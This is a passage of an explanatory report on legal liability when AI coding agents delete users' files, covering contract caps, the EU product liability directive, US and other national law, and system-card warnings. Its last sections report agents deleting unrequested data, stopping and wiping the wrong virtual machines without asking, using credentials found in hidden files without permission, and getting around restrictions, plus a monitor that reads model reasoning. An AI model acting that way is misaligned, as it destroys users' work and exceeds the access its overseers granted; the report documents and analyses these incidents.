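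Loyal Agents, a project that compares the terms AI companies offer consumers, points out that a company building an agent on someone else's model can accept limited duties to its own customers even if the model provider doesn't. A company that did this would take on the risk of errors in a model it doesn't control. It might then ask the provider to share the cost, which would give the provider a financial reason to prevent deletions.

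### Service credits

Cloud hosts promise a different kind of payment. A service credit is a discount on a later bill, which the host promises by contract when its service falls below a stated level. (OpenAI also uses the term for usage that customers buy in advance, as in OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026). That is simply a prepaid balance.)

Amazon's agreement for its rented servers is typical. Amazon promises that the service in each region will be available 99.99% of the time each month, which allows a little over four minutes of downtime. If availability falls below 99.99% but not below 99%, customers can claim a credit of 10% of the month's charges. The credit rises to 30% below 99% availability (more than 7.2 hours of downtime in a 30-day month) and to 100% below 95% (more than 36 hours).

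A shop that pays Amazon $1,000 a month and loses its servers for ten hours can claim $300. It gets the same $300 whether it lost no sales or $50,000 worth, because the credit depends on the bill. Amazon normally applies the credit to future charges, and the shop has to claim it within about two months. Amazon owes nothing else for the downtime under the agreement.

Service credits suit outages fairly well. Customers don't have to prove their losses or win an executive's sympathy to claim a 30% credit, and everyone with the same bill and downtime gets the same amount, however prominent they are.

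Service credits are nearly useless after a deletion. When the Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway's systems were working and carried out the command correctly. A host measures whether its service is available, which it can be even when the customer's data is gone. Amazon also excludes failures that result from the customer's own actions. Even if the two days PocketOS spent without its database had counted as downtime under Amazon's percentages, the company would have received one month's hosting charges.

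### What a $20 subscriber could claim

The losses of the first user in the Codex forum thread show how small these sums are. That user lost about 370 GB of data, bought an external drive for 80 euros and faced an 18-day recovery. Because the user paid in euros, OpenAI's European terms may well have applied, but suppose the same thing happened to an American on a $20 monthly plan.

At $1.15 to the euro, the drive costs $92. The recovery program can run by itself, so the user doesn't lose 18 full days. If the user spends an hour a day checking it and sorting the recovered files, and values that hour at $30, the time comes to $540. The total is $632, not counting the value of any files the program can't recover.

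| | Subscriber for 3 months | Subscriber for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Paid so far | $60 | $240 |
| OpenAI's cap | $100 | $240 |
| Anthropic's or Anysphere's cap | $100 | $120 |
| Google's cap (May 2024 terms) | $200 | $240 |
| Service credit for the deletion | $0 | $0 |

After a year, OpenAI's cap would cover 38% of the $632, and Anthropic's would cover 19%. If the user had lost 18 eight-hour working days, the total would be $4,412, and OpenAI's cap would cover about 5% of it. The caps don't depend on how much data was deleted, so they would be the same for someone who lost 1.5 TB.

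OpenAI has no schedule of service credits for individual ChatGPT subscribers. If it adopted Amazon's percentages, the credit on a $20 plan would be $2, $6 or $20, depending on the downtime. A user whose data Codex deleted would still get no credit, because Codex was running the whole time.

A cap is only the most a company will pay, and under the contract alone the user would most likely get nothing. The user would have to show that OpenAI was legally at fault and overcome the contract's exclusion of lost data. OpenAI could also argue that the drive was an incidental expense, another excluded category. Unless the law requires a refund, the user can't insist on getting back even the latest $20 subscription payment.

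The cap limits what customers can demand, but OpenAI is free to pay more and could send this user $632 without breaking any term. Because customers are guaranteed almost nothing, any substantial payment depends on the company's goodwill, and therefore on who at the company hears about the loss.

### The HERMES.md refunds

In April 2026, some Claude Code users discovered that Anthropic had charged them for extra usage that their subscriptions should have covered. One had paid about $200. This was a billing error and involved no harmful action by an agent, but it is a useful comparison because the loss was an exact sum, and Anthropic had caused it and could repay it without recovering any data.

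Anthropic's subscriptions cover its own tools, but it bills separately for the use of certain outside agents. To tell them apart, it had a system that checked the text sent to the model for signs of an outside agent. Claude Code includes some of a project's version history in that text. If the history contained the file name "HERMES.md", which resembles the name of one of those agents, the system could misclassify Claude Code as an outside tool and bill the user separately.

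Anthropic's support acknowledged the technical error but told the user that it was unable to compensate anyone for errors causing "incorrect billing routing". Many readers of the exchange suspected that an AI had written the reply.

After the complaint spread, Thariq, a Claude Code team member who posts on Hacker News as trq_, announced that everyone affected would get a full refund and, as an apology, usage credits equal to their monthly subscription. He said the team had been working on the problem since it appeared, and that support "wasn't set up to route a complex bug like this to engineering".

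The refund was hardly generous, because these customers had paid fees they didn't owe. Anthropic's terms make payments non-refundable, but they require customers to pay only the applicable fees. Only the extra credits were voluntary. They probably cost Anthropic less than their face value and were worth nothing to customers who had decided to leave.

However, Anthropic promised the same thing to everyone affected by the error, including people who had never complained. This is much fairer than compensating only the person whose complaint spread. It was also easier than it would be after a deletion, because Anthropic could find the wrong charges in its own billing records, but it has no record of what was on a user's disk.

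The promise covered only this error. Another customer, areoform, replied to trq_ about a disputed $200 charge for a gift subscription sent to an address that didn't work. According to areoform, the support bot agreed that the charge was unauthorised, promised that the team would follow up, and closed the conversation. If that is accurate, two customers had failed to get similar sums refunded through support, and only the one whose complaint had spread was promised the money.

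### CrowdStrike and Delta

Contracts limited what software makers owed long before AI agents existed. ConductAtlas finds clauses of this general type for 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks. The best-known recent test of such a clause is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which had far more money at stake than any of the agent cases.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many couldn't restart until someone repaired them by hand. Hospitals, banks and airlines lost their systems, although CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half.

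A few days later, CrowdStrike sent $10 Uber Eats vouchers to people working on the recovery. Many ridiculed the gesture, especially after Uber flagged the vouchers as possible fraud and some recipients couldn't use them. CrowdStrike said it had sent them to its own staff and partners, not to customers, so they were a clumsy thank-you rather than compensation. It later offered customers extra products and longer subscriptions, which, like Anthropic's credits, were worth most to customers who stayed.

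Delta Air Lines recovered more slowly than its competitors. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at more than $500 million. When Delta threatened to sue, CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the "single-digit millions". A cap in that range would cover less than 2% of the losses Delta claimed.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. It argued that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, because testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. It also accused CrowdStrike of computer trespass, saying that Delta had turned off automatic updates but received this one anyway. CrowdStrike blamed the length of the disruption on Delta's outdated systems and said Delta had turned down its offers of help.

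In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrower version of its fraud claim. She didn't decide whether CrowdStrike was liable or how much it might owe. CrowdStrike's lawyer said afterwards that he expected the judge either to reject Delta's case or to limit the damages to single-digit millions.

Gross negligence matters in this case because proving it may let Delta get around the cap. Someone suing over a deletion could try the same approach, for example by showing that the company had known about a dangerous fault for months and done nothing. Reports on the company's own forum would be useful evidence. But Delta could justify years of legal costs because its claim was for $500 million, while a subscriber who lost family photographs has no practical way to pay a lawyer.

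### The case for caps, and the replies

The best argument for a cap on liability is that it keeps the price low. A company that charges $240 a year can't insure every customer against the loss of a business. If it had to, it would raise the price for everyone, including students and hobbyists with little to lose, or stop offering agents to individuals.

How much prices would rise depends on how often agents delete things. Suppose one subscriber in 10,000 lost $5,000 in a year because of an agent. Covering these losses in full would cost 50 cents per subscriber that year, plus the cost of checking claims. These figures are illustrative. OpenAI described the July deletions as extremely rare, and if that's right, it could afford to pay far more than the cap. If deletions are common enough to make full compensation expensive, customers should know that before they buy.

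Checking claims could cost more than paying them. A company can't see what was on an erased disk, and some people would exaggerate or invent losses. Customers whose losses were fully covered might also take less care over backups. An AI company could manage these problems as insurers do, by requiring evidence, setting fixed limits and charging an excess, which means the customer pays the first part of each loss.

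Losses are also unpredictable. The same command might delete a folder of duplicates on one computer and the only copy of a business's accounts on another, and the AI company can't know which when it sells a $20 subscription. Contract law has long limited liability for unforeseeable losses. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854, a carrier was late delivering a broken mill shaft to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The court refused to make him pay the mill's lost profits because he could not reasonably have foreseen them.

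That is a good reason for refusing to pay the lost profits of an unknown business, but a weaker one for refusing to pay for a replacement drive or an attempt at data recovery. A company selling software that can delete files can easily foresee that some customers will need both, and it can find out roughly what they cost. It could keep excluding lost profits and still pay recovery expenses up to a limit of, say, $2,000.

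Users also control much of the risk. They choose the permissions and decide whether to keep backups, which usually cost less than a lawsuit. Someone who turns on full-access mode, ignores a clear warning and has no backup of an important project bears a good part of the blame for losing it.

Users don't control whether an agent misplaces a quotation mark, and they can't test a model before its maker releases it. A contract could reflect this by reducing compensation when the user was careless. The present caps instead set the same limit for a subscriber who kept the sandbox on, approved every command and gave sensible instructions as for one who did none of these things.

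If a very low cap means that a deletion costs OpenAI at most $240 and usually nothing, its contracts also give it little financial reason to prevent the next one. It may still spend money on prevention to protect its reputation or because its engineers are conscientious, but reputational pressure is strongest when the person who lost the files has an audience.

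## What the law makes companies pay for

A liability cap binds a customer only as far as the law allows. For Americans who lose files, the cap usually holds. In the European Union, a new law on defective products overrides such caps from 9 December 2026, but it covers only some kinds of data and excludes most of what people lose to coding agents.

### Negligence and strict liability

A person who sues for negligence has to prove that the company owed them a duty to take care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a loss the law recognises. A bad mistake by the agent doesn't prove carelessness, because the court looks at what people at the company did, such as which tests they ran before release, which complaints they had read and which safeguards they left out.

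American judges sometimes express this as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost (B) is lower than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose again that one subscriber in 10,000 loses $5,000 a year to an agent. P × L is then 50 cents per subscriber, so a tool maker with a million subscribers would be careless to skip a safeguard that prevents all these losses for less than $500,000 a year. The formula is hard for a user to apply because only the company knows how often deletions happen and what a fix would cost.

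Under strict liability, a company has to pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if it tested the product thoroughly. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) compares software sellers under the new European rules to a kettle manufacturer, who is liable for a dangerous kettle however careful the factory was.

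### Software as a product, data as damage

The EU has had strict liability for products since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles this by defining software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Anyone who develops software commercially, including providers of AI systems, is a manufacturer. Free versions count if a company supplies them as part of its business, but open-source software counts only if someone supplies it commercially.

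Information is not a product under the directive, so a publisher isn't strictly liable for what an e-book contains. A model provider might argue that this exception covers its model because the model only produces text. The argument might work for a chatbot whose bad advice a user follows. It is much weaker for an agent, because the application runs the text as commands. The directive's preamble describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution".

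The directive also adds destroyed or corrupted data to the damage a manufacturer must pay for. The preamble gives the example of files deleted from a hard drive and includes the cost of recovering them. Januschewsky points out that the old €500 deduction for property damage no longer applies. At least in principle, this makes it worth claiming a sum as small as the roughly €80 that the first user in the Codex forum thread spent on a drive.

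If the directive applies, a contract can't exclude or limit this liability, so the limit of $100 or a year's subscription in the terms of service doesn't apply. The European Parliament and Council also stopped national governments from capping what a manufacturer pays.

When an agent combines one company's tool with another company's model, the user can claim from either. The directive makes the manufacturer of a product and the manufacturer of a defective component jointly liable, and a component can be a digital service that the product needs to function. A model that Cursor reaches over the internet seems to fit that description. The user could recover the full amount from Anysphere, which could then seek a share from the model provider. This is a fairly good answer to the "nobody's fault" problem that Hopkins and colleagues describe, because the companies have to argue over blame with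 each other after the user has been paid. The model provider can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the tool's design, but the user can still claim from the tool maker.

### When and where the directive applies

The directive covers products that a company places on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but a correction moved it by a day, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith's review of progress in the 27 member states. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so the new law doesn't cover Matt Shumer's files, the 48,000 files or anything else that agents deleted before December.

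The cutoff date is hard to apply to software that its maker updates every week. A user who installs Codex on 10 December gets a program that OpenAI first released long before. An update makes an old product count as new only if it is a "substantial modification". Unless product safety rules set another test, the update has to change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and also create a new hazard or increase the risk. A much more capable model that works unsupervised for hours might well qualify. But the company could reply that it had foreseen this, and it holds the risk assessment that would settle the point. The problem should become less common as companies replace their current products, but it could decide many of the early cases.

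A directive also needs a national law to put it into effect. When Reed Smith counted in late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no visible progress. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and that the government published it on 27 October, so at least four states have now finished. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

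A user in a country that misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law is in a weak position, because a directive alone normally gives nobody a right to sue a private company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. The user may also have a claim against the state for being late, but this is a poor substitute for a claim against the company that made the agent.

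### Proving what the agent did

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would have been hard for the first Codex user, who had few records left. The directive helps claimants in two ways.

Once a claimant has shown enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, which could include the commands recorded on its servers. The company may also have to compile the evidence in an understandable form. According to Reed Smith, the Belgian government has acknowledged that this goes further than Belgium's existing rules. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The duty covers only evidence the company still has, so users have reason to ask it immediately to keep the logs.

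The other is a set of presumptions, which let a court treat something as proved until the company disproves it. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes. The Cursor agent looks like a close software equivalent, since it was supposed to remove one add-on folder but began deleting from the top of the drive.

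A third presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make this presumption easier to use, but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows such wording.

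None of this helps a user who blames the wrong program. The Documents folder on one Mac emptied on the day its owner installed Codex, but the session log was evidence that the agent hadn't caused it, so a claim that the agent was responsible would probably fail.

The hardest point to argue may be that the agent was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and people know that AI models make mistakes. A company could say that an agent which deletes the wrong folder once in 100,000 tasks is as safe as anyone can reasonably expect, and that releasing a safer version later proves nothing about the earlier one. The second argument holds under the directive. But the directive's preamble also says that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. OpenAI said in July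 that deletions of this kind should not happen even without a sandbox, which could make the first argument harder for it to defend in court.

A court would probably find a defect where the agent deleted things unrelated to its task. The loss of the 48,000 files is a harder case, because the task involved deleting an old copy, and a human programmer could also have forgotten about the junctions. But the developer had told the agent to leave the working environment alone.

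### Family photographs and a professor's notes

Suppose a family in Hamburg buys a new agent in January 2027 and asks it to sort their holiday photos, and it deletes 20,000 of them. The photos are private data, so the directive covers them. If a laboratory recovers them for €900, the family can claim that cost. If the family can restore them from a free backup, they have lost no money and can claim nothing for the data.

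The family could receive €900 if the photographs are recovered but almost nothing if they are lost for good. The directive guarantees compensation for material losses, but a family photograph has no market price. It leaves sentimental value to national law, and German law rarely allows compensation for distress unless someone has been injured.

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. While he was at lunch, Claude deleted the syllabus for his current course and a year of notes on constitutional law, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). He recovered everything from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files. Which Claude model and application he used is not public. Baude told the story as a warning to others, and the headline of Tom's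 Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent admitting to "my own carelessness". That admission would do little to prove negligence, which would depend on whether Anthropic had been careless.

Baude could not use the directive because he lost the files in America, a month too early, and recovered them at no reported cost. A professor in Munich who permanently lost the same notes in 2027 could not use it either, because it excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses them privately.

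It excludes physical property only when that property is used exclusively for work, so a laptop used for both work and family life is covered. A file used for both is not. The European Parliament and Council say the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. The worry is understandable, because one faulty update can damage the files of millions of people. But the rule excludes the people who use coding agents most. A freelance programmer on a $20 plan has no more bargaining power than the family in Hamburg and usually has more to lose.

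| Loss, if it happened in the EU under the new rules | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Family photographs that a laboratory can recover | The recovery bill |
| Family photographs that nobody can recover | A valid claim, but perhaps for very little money |
| A professor's lecture notes | Nothing, because of the professional use |
| The 48,000 files of the options project | Nothing if the project was for work; rebuilding costs, perhaps, if it was a hobby |
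| PocketOS's database | Nothing, because only natural persons can claim and the data were professional |

The excluded users can still bring claims under their contracts and under national negligence law, which the directive doesn't change. But the directive's ban on liability caps doesn't apply to those claims.

### Full-access mode, warnings and missing backups

A company facing a claim from the Hamburg family will probably say that the family switched off the sandbox, ignored a warning and kept no backup. These points all matter under the directive, but none of them automatically defeats the claim.

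Full-access mode affects what the public can expect, since people who turn off a safety barrier can't expect its protection. But the company offers the mode to customers, so its use is foreseeable, and the directive requires courts to consider foreseeable use, including misuse that isn't unreasonable. How the company presents the product also matters. A court could find an app misleading if it asks for a folder, as Codex does, and then lets the agent access the whole disk, even if a settings page explains the difference.

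According to the preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Anysphere's clause that users of automatic execution accept all risks would not exclude the company's liability, but it could be evidence that the user knew about the danger.

The company's best defence is that the user had no backup. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault for the damage. The preamble's example is someone who neglects to install an update that would have prevented the harm, and failing to back up irreplaceable files is similar. If a court thought the Hamburg family 30% to blame, they would receive €630 of their €900. A court would probably expect more of a professional programmer than of a family, although the law excludes the programmer's work files anyway.

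A company can't reduce its payment by blaming a third party. If a defect in its tool and a hosting provider's weak deletion rules both contributed to a loss, the company still owes the user the whole amount.

Manufacturers also have a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. Germany allows this defence, but Finland doesn't. An AI company would struggle to use it for deletions, particularly if the company's own safety document had warned of destructive actions before release. The company also can't argue that the defect appeared only after the sale if an update under its control introduced it.

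### Why American law offers less

In the United States, the economic loss rule can block a negligence claim over deleted files before the court considers whether the company was careless. Under the rule, a person generally can't use tort law to recover a financial loss that didn't come from an injury or damage to property. Courts apply it most firmly when the two sides have a contract, because they think the contract should decide who bears the risk. For a subscriber, that contract includes the liability cap. The rule varies by state and has exceptions, and Delta has so far overcome it in its case against CrowdStrike by alleging gross negligence and computer trespass.

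If the lost data count as property, deleting them is property damage, and the rule may not apply. American courts have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether data are property, mostly in insurance disputes. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that a computer had suffered "physical damage" when a power cut erased its programming. Three years later, in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury*, a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. A California appeals court reached a similar result that year in *Ward General v. Employers Fire*, which concerned a lost database.

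These decisions interpret the wording of insurance policies, so a judge in a negligence case could decide differently. New York's highest court has been more willing to treat data like paper documents. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), it held that a person can sue for conversion, the civil counterpart of theft, over electronic records. But conversion requires someone to take control of the property deliberately, so it fits poorly when an agent gets a file path wrong.

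Strict liability claims face a similar difficulty, because American courts have traditionally applied strict liability to tangible products and treated software as a service or as information. This is changing in personal injury cases. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot after her son's suicide. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and Google liable for addictive designs that had harmed a young woman's mental health. News reports said both companies would appeal. Because both cases concerned personal injury, the economic loss rule did not block them, and they help someone whose hard drive was wiped only a little.

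California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. It doesn't create a new right to sue or change the economic loss rule. For example, Anthropic couldn't avoid a claim by saying that Claude had acted by itself, but it could still argue that the user had given Claude too much access.

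The law applies to users of AI as well as its makers. If the car rental businesses had sued PocketOS in California over their missing bookings, PocketOS could not have argued in its defence that the agent acted on its own either. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" for the deletion, and Railway might still be able to make that argument, because the agent wasn't its own.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over unreasonable designs and missing warnings. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, it lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

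### Consumer guarantees in Australia, the UK and India

Some countries protect customers through guarantees, which are promises about quality that the law adds to a sale whatever the contract says. A claim under a guarantee is a claim against the seller, so the economic loss rule doesn't bar it.

Australia's consumer guarantees are among the strongest. A business must provide services with due care and skill, and goods, which include software, must be of acceptable quality. Customers can also claim for reasonably foreseeable losses. In general, anyone who pays up to A$100,000 for a product or service counts as a consumer, even if they bought it for work. Foreign companies can't avoid the guarantees by choosing another country's law. An Australian court rejected this argument from Valve, the American company behind the games shop Steam, in 2016 and later fined it A$3 million for misleading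 customers about their refund rights.

The Australian Codex user, who lost professional work, was in a better legal position than a German freelancer will be under the new directive. The Australian user would still have had to show that OpenAI failed to take due care or that Codex was not of acceptable quality, and to put a figure on the lost income. OpenAI could argue that income from trading software is too speculative to compensate.

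One UK provision seems well suited to harm caused by agents. Under section 46 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader must repair the damage or pay compensation if digital content it supplied damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented it. A contract term excluding this liability would have to pass a fairness test. The Act protects only people acting wholly or mainly outside their work, so it would not cover Baude's British colleagues if they used an agent for work. It also defines digital content as data "produced and supplied in digital form", and a company might argue that a family's own photographs don't qualify because no one supplied them to the family.

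The UK has left the EU, so the new directive doesn't apply in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows some EU rules on goods, and *Transposition Time* (2025), an update from the international law firm CMS, lists Northern Ireland among the places that still had to adopt the directive.

India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 makes manufacturers, sellers and service providers liable for defective products and deficient services. Kumar and colleagues think its definitions are broad enough to include AI, and that the Act may cover, for example, a coding agent that wipes a database without authorisation. The Act doesn't cover free services, so their users may get nothing. Its product liability rules also exclude commercial and economic loss.

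The Indian Act counts mental agony that results from damage to property. If a court accepted that photographs on a disk are property, an Indian family could be compensated for their distress, which the family in Hamburg probably could not. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and its Centre for Responsible AI had seen no consumer cases about AI in Indian courts by August 2026. They suggest that consumers don't know their rights and that the authorities lack technical skill.

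### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known consumer ruling about an AI system comes from Canada. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a normal ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

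Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small disputes. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, found negligent misrepresentation, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

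The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning extends easily to agents. If a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, it is hard to see why it should not be responsible for what its agent does to their files. In other respects, Moffatt's case was much simpler than one about deleted files would be. He had a screenshot of the conversation, he had lost an exact sum of money, and he had given the chatbot no permissions that the airline could blame for the loss.

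A court deciding who pays for deleted files would also have to consider logs, settings and backups. It may be some time before a court decides such a case, and no judgment can exist yet under the new EU rules. Crane contacted lawyers after the PocketOS deletion, and the Australian Codex user sent OpenAI a formal claim, but it is unclear whether either went further. Any settlements are probably confidential, so later claimants can't use them.

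### The cost of a small claim

The American subscriber in the earlier example lost $632. Ten hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour would cost $4,000, more than six times the claim, and an expert to examine the disk would add to the bill. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyer, so this subscriber would lose money even after winning. In Germany the loser generally pays both sides' costs, which helps people with strong cases but makes doubtful ones riskier to bring.

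Small claims courts, which OpenAI's terms allow its American customers to use, remove most of these costs. In California, an individual can claim up to $12,500, the filing fee is $30 to $75, and lawyers generally can't appear for either side at the hearing. A company that has to send an employee to argue about $632 may well decide to pay. For disputes between parties in different EU countries, the European Small Claims Procedure handles claims of up to €5,000, mostly in writing and without a lawyer. A user in Germany could use it against OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which provides the service to European customers.

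A small claims court is cheap to use, but it applies the same law and contract terms, and the judge might have only a few minutes for the hearing. It is also a poor place to obtain a company's server logs. European claimants are better off on this point, because if a company withholds relevant evidence after a court has ordered it to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

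Class actions work best when one fault has hurt many people in the same way. The GPT-5.6 deletions might suit one, since several may have had the same cause. Together, the users could also afford a technical investigation. But an American court must find that the users' common issues outweigh their individual ones, and these users had different settings, backups and losses. OpenAI's and Anysphere's terms also bar class actions.

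The directive leaves consumer organisations in the EU free to sue on behalf of many people. An organisation could prove once that an agent was defective, so that each family would not have to pay for its own expert. It would still need a way to value the data lost from thousands of different disks, and it would have to leave out everyone whose files were for work.

Individual rulings will be slow to clarify the law. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first court decisions will make clear how the German act affects faulty apps. The directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts. A dispute over a €900 recovery bill will seldom reach those courts, because the company can end it at any time by paying the bill.

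## Warning users and reporting incidents

When a company settles a claim over deleted files, other users usually learn nothing about the danger. They depend on the company to warn them, preferably while they can still change a setting or make a backup. After a loss, the harmed user wants to know what happened to their files, other users need to know how to avoid the same loss, and regulators and the public need to know how often such losses happen.

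In July 2026, OpenAI warned users by publishing test results for GPT-5.6 on the day of its release. A week later, after several people had lost files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained the deletions.

### The GPT-5.6 system card

A system card describes how a company tested a new model and what risks it found. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. It had already included the main warning about agents in the card for a limited preview, which began on 26 June, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

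The warning was easy to miss. The July card opens with the six most important findings, and the warning is the last sentence of an item about cybersecurity that doesn't mention deleted files. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 had "a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent", although the rates were low.

The details are in two later sections. In one test, OpenAI gave its models coding tasks in folders where it had planted changes and data that they were supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding overwrites and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, which OpenAI called "slightly below" the older model. But if the score is the share of tasks in which the model left everything intact, failures rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about two fifths. Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 0.73, so on that reading it failed more than twice as often as GPT-5.5.

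OpenAI set up the tasks to make mistakes likely, so these scores don't predict how often Codex deletes things in ordinary use. The scores also came after OpenAI changed how it made its models careful. It had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful, but it trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them, partly so that the model could work more independently. On a stricter measure, which required the model to finish the task correctly and overwrite nothing, Sol and GPT-5.5 tied at 0.44.

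In the other test, which is closer to real work, OpenAI gave each model the beginnings of internal coding sessions to continue in a simulated environment. An automated monitor rated the severity of the model's next turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI never saw Sol take one.

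The scale doesn't measure how much the user loses. An agent that wiped a home directory and one that uploaded a single confidential file to the wrong service could both get a 3.

Sol took level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the simulation, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. In one case, a user had allowed Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone. In another case, Sol searched hidden files for login credentials and used them without permission, much as the PocketOS agent had done with a token in April.

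OpenAI showed the rates only in a chart. Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* puts destructive actions at 0.003% for GPT-5.5 and 0.019% for Sol, a sixfold increase. These figures need some caution because the post also blames Sol for a deletion in April, two months before the preview. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi looked at a different kind of misconduct, getting around restrictions. He read a rate of about 0.25%, or one in 400, from the preview card's chart and called it "kind of a lot".

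Whether 0.019% is low depends on how much people use the model. If Vaughan's figure is right and applies to outside users, a million turns a day would include about 190 destructive actions, compared with 30 for GPT-5.5. Some users would be harmed every day, even though any one programmer would seldom see a destructive action.

OpenAI cautioned that the results were a better guide to risk inside the company than outside it, because outside users work differently. Its staff often use the highest reasoning settings, at which Sol was more persistent than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suspected that this persistence explained part of the increase. Matt Shumer was using Ultra, which thezvi describes as a setting beyond the previous maximum, so the internal results may have been more relevant to him than to most outside users.

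Among the July losses, the cleanup Joey Kudish hadn't requested and the tests Bruno Lemos hadn't requested are close to what OpenAI had described in the card. Shumer's loss matches less closely, because the agent was trying to deal with a temporary directory and got the location wrong. OpenAI's monitor used the model's written reasoning to detect misconduct, so it could easily have missed a mistake the model hadn't identified.

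### What users saw when they chose full access

Few people read a system card before choosing a setting in an app, so the text beside the setting matters more. In May 2026, OpenAI's documentation gave the mode's technical name as "danger-full-access" and explained that it removed the limits on files and network access. A programmer who had to type that name into a configuration file would almost certainly notice the warning in it.

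The app's menu used milder labels. In June they were "Default permissions", "Full access" and "Custom", according to OpenAI's documentation. With the default permissions, Codex asked before editing files outside the project folder. Growth Academy's *Codex Troubleshooting*, a guide by an outside company, described full access as unrestricted access to the internet and "any file on your computer". That description would have corrected the first forum user's belief that the agent would stay in one folder.

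By September, the desktop app's settings explained that full access let the agent edit any file and run commands without approval, and that this "significantly increases the risk of data loss". According to OpenAI, users also had to enable the mode in the settings before they could select it from the permissions menu. The warning is good because users can read about the specific risk when they decide whether to enable the mode. It is unclear whether Shumer or anyone else saw it in July. After the deletions, OpenAI promised to steer users towards safer modes, so it may have added the warning then.

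Even the September wording is about the mode and would be the same for any model. Someone who had chosen full access with GPT-5.5 and switched to Sol in July took on more risk, perhaps without seeing a new warning. One sentence beside the new model's name in the app would have reached that person. Ticong reported the finding in plain words on 15 July, writing that Sol was somewhat more likely to alter unrelated files, but Shumer had already lost his files by then.

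### Whether a warning makes the loss the user's responsibility

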